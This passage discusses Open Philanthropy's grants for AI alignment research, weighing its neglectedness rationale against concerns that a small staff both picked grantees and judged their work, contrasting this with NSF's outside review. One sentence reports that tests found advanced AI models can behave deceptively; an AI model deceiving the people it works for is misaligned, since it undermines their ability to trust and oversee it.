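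Open Philanthropy's original case for the grants contains another reply. It chose AI risk partly because hardly anyone else was funding work on it, so its money was meant to correct an imbalance. This was reasonable in 2016, when the field was still very small. The word "speculative" also fits less well than it once did, because tests have found that advanced AI models can behave deceptively, one of the failures safety researchers had predicted.

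Neither reply fully answers the worry about control. Even if Open Philanthropy picked the right problem, its small staff chose which professors to support and later judged whether the work had gone well. In NSF's competition, donors helped fund the research, but outside scientists reviewed the proposals. Open Philanthropy could not easily have used outside reviewers in 2016, because few qualified people had thought about alignment. By 2023 many more had, including some whom its own grants had helped to train.
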